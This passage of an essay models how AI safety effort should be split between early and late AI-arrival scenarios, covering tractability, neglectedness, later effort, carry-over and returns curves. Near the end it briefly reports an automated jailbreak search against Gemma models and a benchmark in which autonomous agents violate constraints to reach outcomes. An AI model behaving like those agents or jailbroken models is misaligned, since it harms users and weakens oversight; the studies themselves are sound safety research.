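Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once plausibly pass this test, so it suggests that they concentrate on early arrival. It advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, partly because large sums are hard to spend well at short notice. For trajectory work it tentatively suggests 2045, though it is unsure whether such work will become easier or harder by then. People will understand the problems better, but the safety community will probably have less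 influence over whoever is building AI, especially if a government or a Chinese company is in charge. Tractability therefore depends on who is doing the work as well as on the arrival date, so no single estimate fits a field made up of researchers, funders and campaigners.

Greenblatt favours putting effort into early-arrival scenarios partly because people think more concretely about events that are close, which he expects to help them avoid mistakes. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, which bears on tractability because he thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He says this depends on his views about how high the risk is and which work is best.

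A simple model shows why each scenario's weight depends on its level of risk. Suppose that a given amount of work always changes the odds of a takeover by the same small proportion. The work then reduces the probability of takeover most when the risk is 50%, and less as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. If the risk were 40% in the 2027 scenario and 15% in the 2035 scenario, the same work would reduce it by about 1.9 times as many percentage points in 2027, which passes both Mia's test and Will's. If the two scenarios are equally likely, then after allowing for the lower value of the future in the 2027 scenario, 2027 would have about 1.5 times the weight of 2035 on Mia's figures and 1.2 times on Will's. With logarithmic returns and only these two scenarios, 2027 would get 59% of the effort on Mia's figures and 55% on Will's. But if the 2027 risk were 95%, the same work would reduce it by less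 than half as much as in 2035, and 2035 would have the higher weight.

Greenblatt's case is strongest for takeover work. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that a large part of the field should work on making the future better, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He currently accepts neither claim but says he is very uncertain. Forethought tentatively accepts the second. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what kind of work the field should do, and the best split of effort across arrival dates can differ between kinds of work.

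If nothing anyone does can change the outcome in a scenario, its tractability is zero and so is its weight. The scenario should get no effort under any returns curve, including the square-root and logarithmic curves, which otherwise give every scenario some. Tractability can also be zero for one kind of work, such as training new doctoral students for an arrival in 2027, while other kinds remain useful.

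Smaller errors about tractability are harder to notice. Vaintrob (2025) warns that an approach may solve only a small part of a problem even with unlimited money, in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Vaintrob doubts, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero, and some approaches may achieve nothing at all.

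Vaintrob also shows how a vague definition can inflate an estimate. Suppose someone redefines a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem becomes about 1,000 times as important. People who make these estimates often assume that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, and under that rule the project looks at least ten times better than before, although the next vaccine would still go to the same person. A planner could make the same mistake with late arrival by taking the whole value of the long-term future as the stakes, then judging tractability by the small part of it that anyone today knows how to influence. To avoid this, the planner has to assess stakes and tractability for the same problem.

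### Counting neglectedness once

People often compare causes by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness, which works for deciding where the next unit of effort should go. But in the allocation model, the returns curve already accounts for neglectedness, so a planner who also raised a scenario's weight because it was neglected would count neglectedness twice.

This mistake is easy to make with estimates of leverage, since they usually include neglectedness already. In the earlier example, early arrival has a 30% probability and three times the leverage of late arrival, so the scores are 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose returns are logarithmic and early arrival currently has one researcher for every five on late arrival. If the planner uses these scores as weights in the model, early arrival gets 56% of the effort.

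Early arrival has three times the leverage only because so few people are working on it, so the planner has to remove the effect of existing effort to find the correct weights. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return is the weight divided by the effort, so the planner multiplies each score by the effort already there. Early arrival's weight is then 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, and late arrival's is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5. The best split gives early arrival about 20% of researchers. It now has one in six, or 17%, so the field should move only a few people towards it.

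The weights matter even when one scenario is clearly neglected. An EA Forum post, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, points out that diminishing returns do not guarantee that the more neglected cause is the better one to support. Under logarithmic returns, a scenario with a fifth of another's effort but a tenth of its weight has half the marginal return, so effort should move away from it.

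### How accurate the weights have to be

Every part of the weight is uncertain, so it matters how much a planner loses by getting it wrong. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, studied this for probabilities by extending the single-funder model he built with Corlouer. The funder is unsure which of two AGI forecasts is right, a short one with a median of 2027 or a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had a median of 2039. Cook worked out the best spending schedule for different degrees of belief in each forecast. He then calculated how much a funder who changed their mind would gain by switching to the new schedule, assuming the new belief was right.

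Changing the probability of the short forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a move between 40% and 60% made very little difference. The gains were large only for a funder who had been nearly certain of the wrong forecast. Moving from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one improved the result by about 40%, and the opposite move by about 20%. But Cook also reports that people wrongly confident in the short forecast gain the most, which seems to conflict with those two figures, so it's unclear which mistake is worse. He based the inputs on his own guesses and was less confident in these results than in the earlier ones about spending.

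His funder was choosing when to spend rather than how to divide effort between scenarios, but the allocation model behaves similarly. In the worked example with square-root returns, a planner who gives early arrival a 25% chance puts 64% of the effort there. If the right probability were 35%, the best share would be 82%, but keeping the 64% share would lose only about 2% of the possible benefit. If the planner were 95% sure of late arrival when the right probability of early arrival was 95%, their split would achieve only about a fifth of the possible benefit.

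Some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, changed their estimates by well over ten points during 2026, so Cook's result gives them little reason to keep their old plans.

People can often only guess stakes and tractability to within a factor of several, so errors about them may well be larger than errors about probability. In the same worked example, if stakes times tractability for early arrival were really 2 instead of the planner's 4, the 64–36 split would lose about 6% of the possible benefit. If the product were 0.4, the loss would be about 30%.

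## Effort that will be added later if AI arrives late

The worked example treats today's 100 researcher-years as all the work that either scenario will get. This is nearly true if AI arrives in two years, because most of the people who could prepare for it already work in the field. It is badly wrong if AI arrives in 2045, because some of the people who would prepare for it are still at school, and governments and philanthropists may by then be spending far more on safety than they do now.

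When returns diminish, work that other people will do later makes today's work less valuable. One reader of Ord's 2014 Global Priorities Project essay on the timing of labour commented that people should start early because they would then do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. The reply is right if early and late work are equally useful, because the benefit then depends on the total work done by the deadline, and an extra unit is worth as much as the last unit in that total.

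### Cotton-Barratt's first model

Cotton-Barratt based his 2015 comparison on that total. He considered roughly human-level AI arriving either "soon", by 2035, or "later", between 2035 and 2085. He left out arrival after 2085 because current work probably matters less in that case.

In his first model, nothing anyone does today changes how much work other people do. One more unit of work on a scenario is worth the probability of that scenario, p, times the chance that the unit makes the difference between solving the safety problem and failing. Because he assumes logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to 1 divided by r, the total work the scenario will have received by its deadline. He also multiplies by n, the relevance of work done now compared with work done just before the deadline. Dividing the value for early arrival by the value for late arrival gives three ratios:

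value(early)/value(late) = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

The relevance term is there because people who prepare for a distant event often prepare for the wrong thing, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness. Work on early arrival has this problem too. When Cotton-Barratt announced his results in *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked what such work would look like. He suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, finding ways to contain an AI system, and collecting good data on human values. He thought all of these might prove useless but could still be worth trying.

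His colleagues gave eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five of each other ratio without one.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, late to early (second model only) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

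With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, the roughly threefold advantage for early arrival.

That figure ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate of all three ratios, to 153, using the highest. The result is steadier if only one ratio changes at a time. With the other two at their medians, only the lowest estimate of total work (1.4) favors work on late arrival. With the probability ratio fixed at 0.22, work on early arrival comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 pairings of relevance and total-work estimates. But the estimates are guesses by a few people at one institute, who probably influenced each other's views.

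Cotton-Barratt also left a term out of the simple version because he thought it would be close to 1. The term reflects how many orders of magnitude the difficulty of each problem might span. With a wider span, each tenfold increase in work adds less to the chance of success. If the early problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the late problem's only three, the 3.3 would halve.

Uncertainty about the total work adds a further difficulty, which he mentions only briefly. The value of a unit of work depends on 1 divided by the total, so a planner should average that quantity rather than the total itself. Suppose late arrival has an 80% chance of receiving ten times as much work as early arrival and a 20% chance of receiving the same amount. If early arrival's total is set to 1, the average of 1 divided by late arrival's total is 0.28 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), the same as if late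 arrival were certain to receive about 3.6 times as much work. This lowers the first model's result from 3.3 to 1.2.

A 20% chance of so little later work is plausible. In 2020 Kokotajlo asked other forum users *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* if AI arrives soon or late. One answer was that people might neglect both early and very late arrival. A very late arrival might follow an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, and by then people might have dismissed safety researchers as doomsayers. Even a small chance of this is a good reason to do some work on late arrival now.

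### If work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt doubted the first model's assumption that today's work has no effect on later work, so his second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that the total work on each scenario grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. Raising the total on one scenario by 1% today therefore leaves it 1% higher at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so neither the arrival date nor the amount of later work affects the comparison between scenarios.

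Two things remain, the probabilities and the percentage that one unit adds to the work done so far. For example, if people have already spent 30 researcher-years on late arrival and 10 on early arrival, one more adds 3.3% to the first and 10% to the second. The ratio is therefore

value(early)/value(late) = p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early)

where h is the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much. Two of the five estimates of h(late)/h(early), 6.5 and 10, would reverse that. The relevance ratio has dropped out, presumably because today's work now matters mainly for the later work it attracts, which people can aim better. If it belonged in the formula, the result would be 0.99, almost a tie.

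Cotton-Barratt thought his assumptions about growth favoured late arrival. Interest in a problem depends partly on outside events, and growth may level off well before the deadline. He concluded that work on late arrival is useful now mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people doing it should plan accordingly.

His probability ratio of 0.22 is the most out of date of the medians, since some forecasters now expect AI well beyond human level before 2035. Someone who thinks arrival by 2035 is as likely as arrival afterwards would set the ratio to 1. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour early arrival. The second model's result favours early arrival whenever early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. The other medians have probably shifted too, so these results are only a rough guide.

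### What the logarithm contributes

At the end of his appendix, Cotton-Barratt warns that both models depend heavily on logarithmic returns, and that the conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate. He doesn't test this, but it is easy to test using his medians.

Suppose instead that returns grow as total work to the power a, with the same constant for both scenarios. In the first model, ten times as much work on late arrival then divides its marginal return by 10 to the power (1 − a), rather than by 10. This divisor is 5.0 when a is 0.3 and 3.2 when a is 0.5. In the second model, 1% more work now brings a larger benefit when the total is larger, so late arrival gains by a factor of 10 to the power a. The table keeps all his medians, including the tenfold difference in total work, and shows whether the next unit of work is worth more on early or late arrival.

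| Returns | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | early, 3.3 times | late, 1.5 times |
| a = 0.3 | early, 1.65 times | late, 3.0 times |
| a = 0.5 | early, 1.04 times | late, 4.8 times |
| a = 0.7 | late, 1.5 times | late, 7.6 times |

At a = 0.5, work on early arrival has almost no advantage in the first model. Cotton-Barratt's argument that the field was neglecting early arrival therefore depends on returns diminishing quickly and on late arrival getting much more work. Returns could also diminish faster than the logarithm suggests. If so many people prepare for late arrival that they are almost certain to solve the problem, one more person adds almost nothing.

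The case for prioritising early arrival depends less on the curve under more recent probabilities. With a probability ratio of 1 and a = 0.5, the first model favours early arrival by a factor of 4.7, and the two scenarios come out about level in the second.

### Later effort in the worked example

Later effort also changes how a planner should divide a whole budget. Take the worked example (weights of 1 and 0.75, 100 researcher-years) with logarithmic returns, and suppose that if AI arrives late, other people will add G researcher-years before the deadline. The planner maximises

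log(early effort) + 0.75 × log(late effort now + G)

Without later effort, the split is 57 to 43. If G is 50, the combined effort is 150, and 57% of that is about 86. The planner puts 86 of today's researcher-years into early arrival and 14 into late arrival, and later workers bring the late total to 64. When G reaches 75, the combined effort is 175, and 57% of that is all of today's 100. For any larger G, early arrival's 57% share exceeds today's budget, and later work can't be moved to early arrival, so the best plan is to spend all of today's budget on early arrival and leave late arrival to later workers.

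Real fields easily pass that threshold. For example, if a field has 100 researchers and AI will arrive in either three years or 13, the field can divide 300 researcher-years between the two scenarios before the early date. The threshold is then 225 researcher-years (0.75 × 300). If AI doesn't arrive early, the same researchers will work for ten more years, which adds 1,000 researcher-years of preparation for late arrival even if the field never grows.

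Returns in this example diminish as much as they did before, and late arrival still gets plenty of work, but the mixture is now spread over time. Diminishing returns can therefore justify dividing the total effort up to the deadline between scenarios while all of today's budget goes to one of them. So if most safety researchers are preparing for early arrival now, that alone doesn't show that they have forgotten about diminishing returns. Preparing for early arrival now and late arrival later may be the right way to diversify.

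The conclusion assumes that a researcher-year spent on late arrival today is worth the same as one spent on it later. If a researcher-year spent today is worth m later ones, the threshold for putting everything into early arrival rises from 75 to 75 × m. The table shows early arrival's share of today's 100 researcher-years.

| Later effort G | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
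| 50 | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| 75 | 100% | 71% | 61% |
| 225 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 750 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the example of 100 researchers, with 300 researcher-years now and 1,000 later, late arrival deserves a share of today's effort only if m is above about 4.4. With square-root returns, later effort reduces the value of today's work less, so an m above 2.4 is enough. Here too, working on late arrival now is easier to justify when returns diminish more slowly.

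### Work that cannot wait

Ord's Global Priorities Project essay gives rough numbers for m, which differ enormously between kinds of work. He thought that specific research done decades in advance could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk, someone might do it anyway, or better tools might make it easy. That gives an m below 0.1, so this research should wait. But he also thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later work. More generally, he guessed that work on growth or on steering the field in a better direction might be worth ten times as much now as later.

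In the example of 100 researchers, late arrival gets 24% of today's effort if m is 10 and 41% if m is 100. All of that should go into growth or better direction, since specific research falls far short of the threshold. But Ord warned against growing as fast as possible, because a movement that takes in people too quickly may lose its original values or collapse. The model also treats every hour of recruiting as equally productive, which won't be true once the most interested people have joined.

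Ord's guesses also assumed plenty of time, since in 2014 he expected most AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away. At about 20% growth a year, an hour turns into a hundred in 25 years, but only into about 11 over the 13 years in the example. Passing the threshold of 4.4 in that time takes growth of about 12% a year. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, from which much of the safety field comes, has grown by 10–25% a year, so recruiting at that rate might or might not pass the threshold. A person can do much better than the average, however. Someone who spends a year training two researchers, who then each spend five years preparing for late arrival, has an m of 10 if the two would otherwise have done something unrelated.

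Waiting is also less safe than the two-scenario example makes it look. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, forecasters will probably still see some chance of arrival within three years, so planners who follow the same rule will again put everything into the nearest dates. This is fine for research that takes a year or two, because they will be studying the systems of 2035. But they will never start a ten-year project, because something will always be more urgent.

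Ord's examples of slow work that paid off are of this kind. He cites the founding of AI governance as a field and Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that launching it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. These are strong examples of compounding, but he chose them knowing that they had worked. Many attempts to start movements and fields fail, and a planner would need to know how often that happens before setting m.

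When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, Ord accepted most of the case for early arrival but objected to advising everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. Some problems need years of thought, such as how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. He compared this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear bombers but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord said that many people who now think an agreement between the United States and China would be impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question.

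This kind of work is hard to make up for later by hiring more people. Forethought thinks that if AI arrives late, people may have time to use human-level AI labour. That labour could make G enormous for research, which is another reason to leave research on late arrival until later. It would help much less with tasks that depend on trust between governments, or on seeing how an institution copes with events. Ord made a similar point about AI in senior jobs in the interview, saying that extra copies of an AI can't gain experience of things that haven't happened yet. Forethought also warns that delaying work for late arrival sometimes has a downside, and suggests that building a strong safety field in China will probably take a long time.

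Influence over AI developers may also get more expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's model of a single funder, each unit of spending buys less influence as more groups compete for it, which favors spending early. In the model, a funder who expects AGI soon should still save for late arrival only in rare cases. Success had to be unlikely soon but much more likely after a few decades of preparation, the risk of another catastrophe in the meantime had to be low, and influence had to be either unimportant or slow to rise in price. Cook and Corlouer admit that their model handles research by other people poorly, and that this matters most for funders who expect AI to arrive late, so the model can't settle how much later effort to rely on.

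*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an EA Forum post, presents a simple model of spending on safety research. Its author adapted the model to labour in the comments, but was unsure whether this version was right. With a median arrival date of 2050, a 20% return on recruiting and training, and only 1% of the necessary capacity in place, the model put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. If AI arrived in 2028, a field that followed this plan would have done no research to prepare for it.

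Many slow projects don't compound, and the case for delaying or skipping them is much stronger. A post first published on Multiplier gives the example of a master's degree in public policy. A student would spend 2027 and 2028 on the degree, then be 40% more effective through 2036, when the advantage would end. The example uses estimates, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. On those numbers, taking the degree is slightly better than starting work at once (1.4 × 45%, or 63%, against 60%).

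The author then multiplies the period before 2029 by three and the period after 2036 by one third, partly because many more people will be working on the problem later. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights of the four periods are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Taking the degree now scores 61% and starting work scores 87%. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. The multipliers come from a slightly different survey question, and the author says they may be completely wrong. They already account for later effort, as well as the advantage of being able to aim work more precisely at early arrival, so a planner who uses them shouldn't subtract later effort again.

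A slow project may also keep some of its value if AI arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an incomplete line of research could guide AIs that do research, which might otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This argument applies better to research agendas than to a half-built organisation or a student halfway through a degree.

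The later-effort condition applies to the field as a whole, but m can vary widely between individuals, which supports Ord's advice to specialise. A first-year undergraduate gives up almost nothing by starting a ten-year project, because they can do little before 2028 anyway, while an experienced researcher who could improve the monitoring of current models this year gives up a lot.

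## Work that helps in more than one scenario

An experienced researcher who improves the monitoring of current models this year may also help if AI arrives in 2038. The method might still work on that year's systems, and the researcher will know more about the problem. The worked example leaves out this carry-over, the fraction of the work aimed at one scenario that still counts if the other happens. If the carry-over is large enough, a planner should put all effort into early arrival, even though returns diminish as fast as before.

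### How much carry-over is enough

Take the worked example with logarithmic returns, weights of 1 and 0.75, 100 researcher-years and no later effort. Suppose that a fraction s of early-arrival work also counts if AI arrives late, while late-arrival work does nothing for early arrival. If x researcher-years go to early arrival, the planner maximises

log(x) + 0.75 × log(100 − x + s × x)

Start with all 100 on early arrival. Late arrival then already has the equivalent of 100 × s researcher-years. Moving one researcher-year across costs early arrival 1% of its effort, which lowers the expected benefit by 0.01. Late arrival gains 1 − s of a researcher-year, because it loses the carry-over from the year that moved. That gain is worth 0.75 × (1 − s) / (100 × s). The planner should leave everything on early arrival if the gain is no bigger than the loss:

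0.75 × (1 − s) ≤ s, so s ≥ 0.75/1.75 = 3/7, or about 43%

The threshold matches late arrival's 43% share without any carry-over because, with logarithmic returns, the best plan below the threshold always gives late arrival the equivalent of 43 researcher-years. When s is 20%, for example, the plan puts 71 researcher-years into early arrival, which count as 14 for late arrival, and the remaining 29 into late arrival itself. When s reaches 43%, putting all 100 into early arrival supplies the full 43.

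The threshold therefore changes with the weights. In the next table, only the probability changes, while stakes times tractability stays at 4 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival.

| Probability of early arrival | Carry-over needed, logarithmic returns | Carry-over needed, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 25% | 43% | 29% |
| 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% |

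Carry-over from late-arrival work to early arrival raises the threshold slightly. If a fifth of late-arrival work also counts early, moving a researcher-year from early to late reduces the work that counts early by only 0.8 of a researcher-year. The threshold in the worked example becomes 0.75/(0.75 + 0.8), or about 48%. Later effort by other people has a larger effect and lowers the threshold, to 14% if they will add 50 researcher-years before a late arrival.

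A planner slightly below the threshold loses little by ignoring late arrival. At s = 30%, the best split is 82–18. Putting everything on early arrival wastes the equivalent of about 4% of the budget, less than the 6% that the original 57–43 split would waste. At s = 10%, putting everything on early arrival wastes about 30%.

### The dispute over transfer

In his reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt wrote that he expects work focused on early arrival to transfer "pretty well" to late arrival in most areas, and that transfer the other way tends to look worse in practice. He gave no figures for either kind of transfer. If early arrival means within the next five years, which he thinks has a 50% chance, and the 4-to-1 ratio holds, then a transfer rate of only 20% would justify putting all effort into work focused on early arrival. For someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance, the rate would have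 to be 69%. Two people could therefore agree on how well work transfers and still disagree about whether anyone should focus on late arrival.

One reason to expect the asymmetry is that work aimed at an early arrival would be finished before either date, while an early arrival would interrupt work aimed at a late one. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that the interruption matters less than it seems, since AIs could take up the unfinished work. A critic of the post agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought a short deadline still cut its usefulness by a factor of about ten. This disagreement has little effect on the split, which depends much more on how much early-arrival work helps if arrival is late. If a tenth of late-arrival work counts toward an early arrival, the threshold is 45%, and if a fifth does, it is 48%.

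Forethought agrees with Greenblatt in part. It thinks many strategies help over a range of dates, and that direct work on early arrival builds a research community that could move to other problems if AI takes longer. But some of its examples depend on the date. Supporting candidates for state or junior national office makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they would have time to move up to more influential posts. Investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense if AI arrives soon, because over a longer period a slump could wipe out the gains or rivals could overtake those companies.

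A single value of s can hide gaps like these. Suppose early work helps fully with problems that make up half of late arrival's weight, and not at all with the other half, such as building political careers. The average carry-over is 50%, which is above the threshold. But the best plan still puts 21% of the budget into the second half, because otherwise nobody would work on it.

Some early work may also do harm if AI arrives late. Greenblatt thinks the harm is usually small, though he wants people who focus on early arrival to keep it in mind. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about safety people sacrificing their principles to appeal to whichever companies are in the lead. If AI arrives in the late 2030s, other companies may be ahead, and the people who compromised may have less credibility with them. People can also use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building more powerful systems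 in the hope of making them safe, which may make it arrive sooner. Such harm reduces s. If AI arrives late, and half of early work keeps 60% of its value while the other half does harm equal to 20% of its value, the average is only 20%.

Research on how people use AI and how it affects them may be useful whatever the arrival date. The essay *Societal impacts research has no timeline* argues that it is, and that people who expect AI soon undervalue it because they associate it with long timelines. The essay limits this argument to worlds in which AI goes well and transforms society quickly, so it offers little evidence on whether work to prevent a takeover is also useful across arrival dates.

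### How fast research becomes obsolete

The only numerical estimate of how much current safety research would stay useful if AGI arrived late is a guess from 2022. For the model of a single funder that he built with Corlouer, Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the large language models of the time would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. He spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs.

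Cook's guesses are all below 43%, the threshold for putting all the effort into early arrival. If the late scenario is an arrival in 2050, and the other assumptions of the worked example hold, early arrival should get 58% of the effort at the bottom of Cook's range and 82% at the top, which leaves at least 18% for late arrival. With square-root returns the threshold is 29%, and Cook's highest guess is just high enough to justify putting everything into early arrival.

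How much value research keeps depends on how late the late scenario is. The table below assumes that research loses value at a constant rate. Cook seems to have divided by 38 years to convert his guesses into yearly rates, but 2050 is only 28 years after 2022, so the first two rows use 28. The other rows use the rates Cook chose for the model.

| Type of work | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 28 years |
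|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model research, low guess | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Language-model research, high guess | 65% | 42% | 30% |
| All research, rate used in the model (3% a year) | 74% | 55% | 43% |
| Influence over AI development (25% a year) | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

For two scenarios ten years apart, such as 2028 and 2038, some guesses about language-model research are above the threshold and others are below it. The rate for all research is milder, partly because Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers and safe models, as well as technical knowledge, as part of the stock of research.

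These percentages differ from s because work aimed at late arrival also loses value over time. Someone who tries in 2026 to prepare for 2050 will get some things wrong. If a researcher-year aimed at late arrival keeps half its value and one aimed at early arrival keeps 30%, s is 60%. With logarithmic returns and no later effort, only the ratio of these two values affects the split. Cook's range would then be 2% to 60%, which includes the threshold. His figures probably understate the case for concentrating on early arrival, though nobody has estimated by how much.

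Constant decay is also unrealistic. Research on transformers might stay useful for years and then lose most of its value when developers adopt a different design. Suppose s is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The best split then gives late arrival 20% of the effort, even though putting everything on early arrival would be best if s were known to be 50%, the average. This is because separate late-arrival work is worth most when little early work survives. Uncertainty about carry-over is therefore a reason to keep some late-arrival work going.

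*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) gives some evidence about how results last from one generation of models to the next. Researchers used an automated search to find prompts that made four generations of Google's Gemma models produce harmful content. Prompts that worked on one generation rarely worked on another, with success rates between 1.4% and 7.9%, so a list of one model's weaknesses is of little use for the next. The search method still worked on the newest generation, which produced harmful content in about 12% of attempts.

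Good safety test results may not carry over to newer models either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five of the newer models and rose in four, including by about 23 percentage points in xAI's Grok and about 15 in OpenAI's GPT. Even if an older model had behaved well, its developer would have had to repeat the test on the newer one.

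Both studies measure how well results about particular models carry over to later ones, and such results are probably the least durable kind of safety knowledge. Neither measures what fraction of a research programme stays useful, and the Gemma study used only three runs per model. Both compare successive language models, while a 2038 system might work quite differently. The tests carried over much better than their results, so research that produces a reusable method should have a higher s than research that describes one system. For example, a researcher who has trained a language model to misbehave and studied whether the misbehaviour spreads to other tasks could run a similar experiment on a different kind of AI.

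### Findings, people and institutions

Research that is no longer useful in itself can still help by training or attracting people. Cook notes that language-model research, for example, could make later work cheaper by drawing talent into the field. He set this effect to zero in his model because he was unsure whether it would outweigh the growing amount new researchers have to learn.

A planner estimating how much early-focused work would help if AI arrives late has to avoid counting people twice. If today's 100 researchers will keep working until a late arrival, their future work already counts as later effort. The estimate should include only what early-focused work adds, such as recruits who would otherwise have done something unrelated, or skills that existing researchers would otherwise lack.

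Even so, most of the carry-over could come from people. Suppose that, if AI arrives late, a researcher-year aimed at late arrival is worth 10 units for its findings and 10 for the people it trains or attracts, while one aimed at early arrival is worth 1 unit for its findings and 8 for the people. Then s is 9/20, or 45%, just above the threshold, even though only a tenth of the findings carry over. These numbers are invented, and they leave out a possible drawback of early-focused training. Someone who spends three years learning the details of current models may find it hard to change direction, or may not want to.

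Greenblatt has argued that flexible people who care a lot about doing good are very useful, and that funders put too little into general community building and retreats. He meant building a community concerned with the long-term future, not AI safety training specifically. If he's right, a field focused on early arrival could make more of its work useful in later scenarios by recruiting people who can switch problems. Forethought warns that movements can also fizzle out over long periods, so even flexible people may no longer be available in 20 years.

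Connections with AI companies may fade faster than people's skills. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence over AI development has a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that safety advocates know may become less important and new ones may appear. If this guess is right, a planner would have about 8% of those connections left in 2038. Cook was very unsure of the rate, but even the slowest decay in his 90% interval leaves only 22% after ten years.

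Norms could last longer, because they don't depend on the same company staying in front. Ord wants developers to treat it as wrong to build AI whose reasoning humans can't read, and he thinks the norm would be harder to break the longer it lasted. He suggests strengthening it with agreements between companies, research standards and protection for whistleblowers. The norm would also make today's monitoring research more useful later, because systems in 2038 would be more likely to reason in a form people could still check. But it would have to spread to companies that don't yet exist and to countries whose developers may see an advantage in ignoring it.

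## How fast returns to safety work diminish

Later effort and carry-over may still leave a gap in the preparations for late arrival, but filling it is worth little if the returns exponent is close to 1. The evidence about the exponent comes mostly from other sciences and an argument about ignorance, with a few guesses about AI safety itself.

### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives the formulas behind Cotton-Barratt's argument that returns are logarithmic when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If the work needed to solve it lies between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer, the chance that z units of work will be enough is

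ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit of work adds

1 / (z × w), where w = ln(y/x)

For the earlier range of 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, w is 6.9. The hundredth researcher-year therefore adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success, and the thousandth adds a tenth of that.

These figures are for a planner deciding before any work begins. After z units of work without success, the planner can rule out every difficulty below z, and the next unit has a 1/(z × ln(y/z)) chance of solving the problem. That chance is 0.22 percent after 100 researcher-years and 0.04 percent after 1,000, a fivefold drop instead of a tenfold one. Returns to further work remain logarithmic in total effort, but the failures so far have narrowed the range of possible difficulties, which raises the weight of the scenario that has had more work.

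The upper limit, y, is itself a guess. Someone with no idea of the scale would end up with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The next unit of work then has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, where z is the work already done and α depends on how likely the planner thinks extreme difficulty is. The marginal return is again proportional to 1/z. However, this version always leaves a fair chance of solving the problem in the next few minutes, which is hard to believe of most research.

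The Global Priorities Project suggests a rough test: a planner is uncertain enough to use this argument if no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability. A distribution spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years narrowly fails, because each factor of ten holds a third of the probability. To pass, it would have to extend to about 22,000 researcher-years.

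Partial knowledge of how hard a problem is changes how returns to work on it diminish. If a safety method needs an unknown amount of research and then 1,000 researcher-years of routine engineering, the total must be above 1,000 researcher-years, and many of the possible totals are close to that, so the first few hundred researcher-years cannot solve the problem by themselves. If people know a slow, repetitive method that would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years and are looking for a quicker one, returns are roughly logarithmic until effort approaches 100,000 researcher-years, where the chance of success jumps.

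The formulas also assume that the problem has a solution. If there is a 40% chance that it does, working on it is 40% as valuable. This lowers the scenario's weight but does not change the shape of the curve.

### A field with many problems

Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from a single problem to a field of many separate problems, which better models safety work that helps incrementally. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

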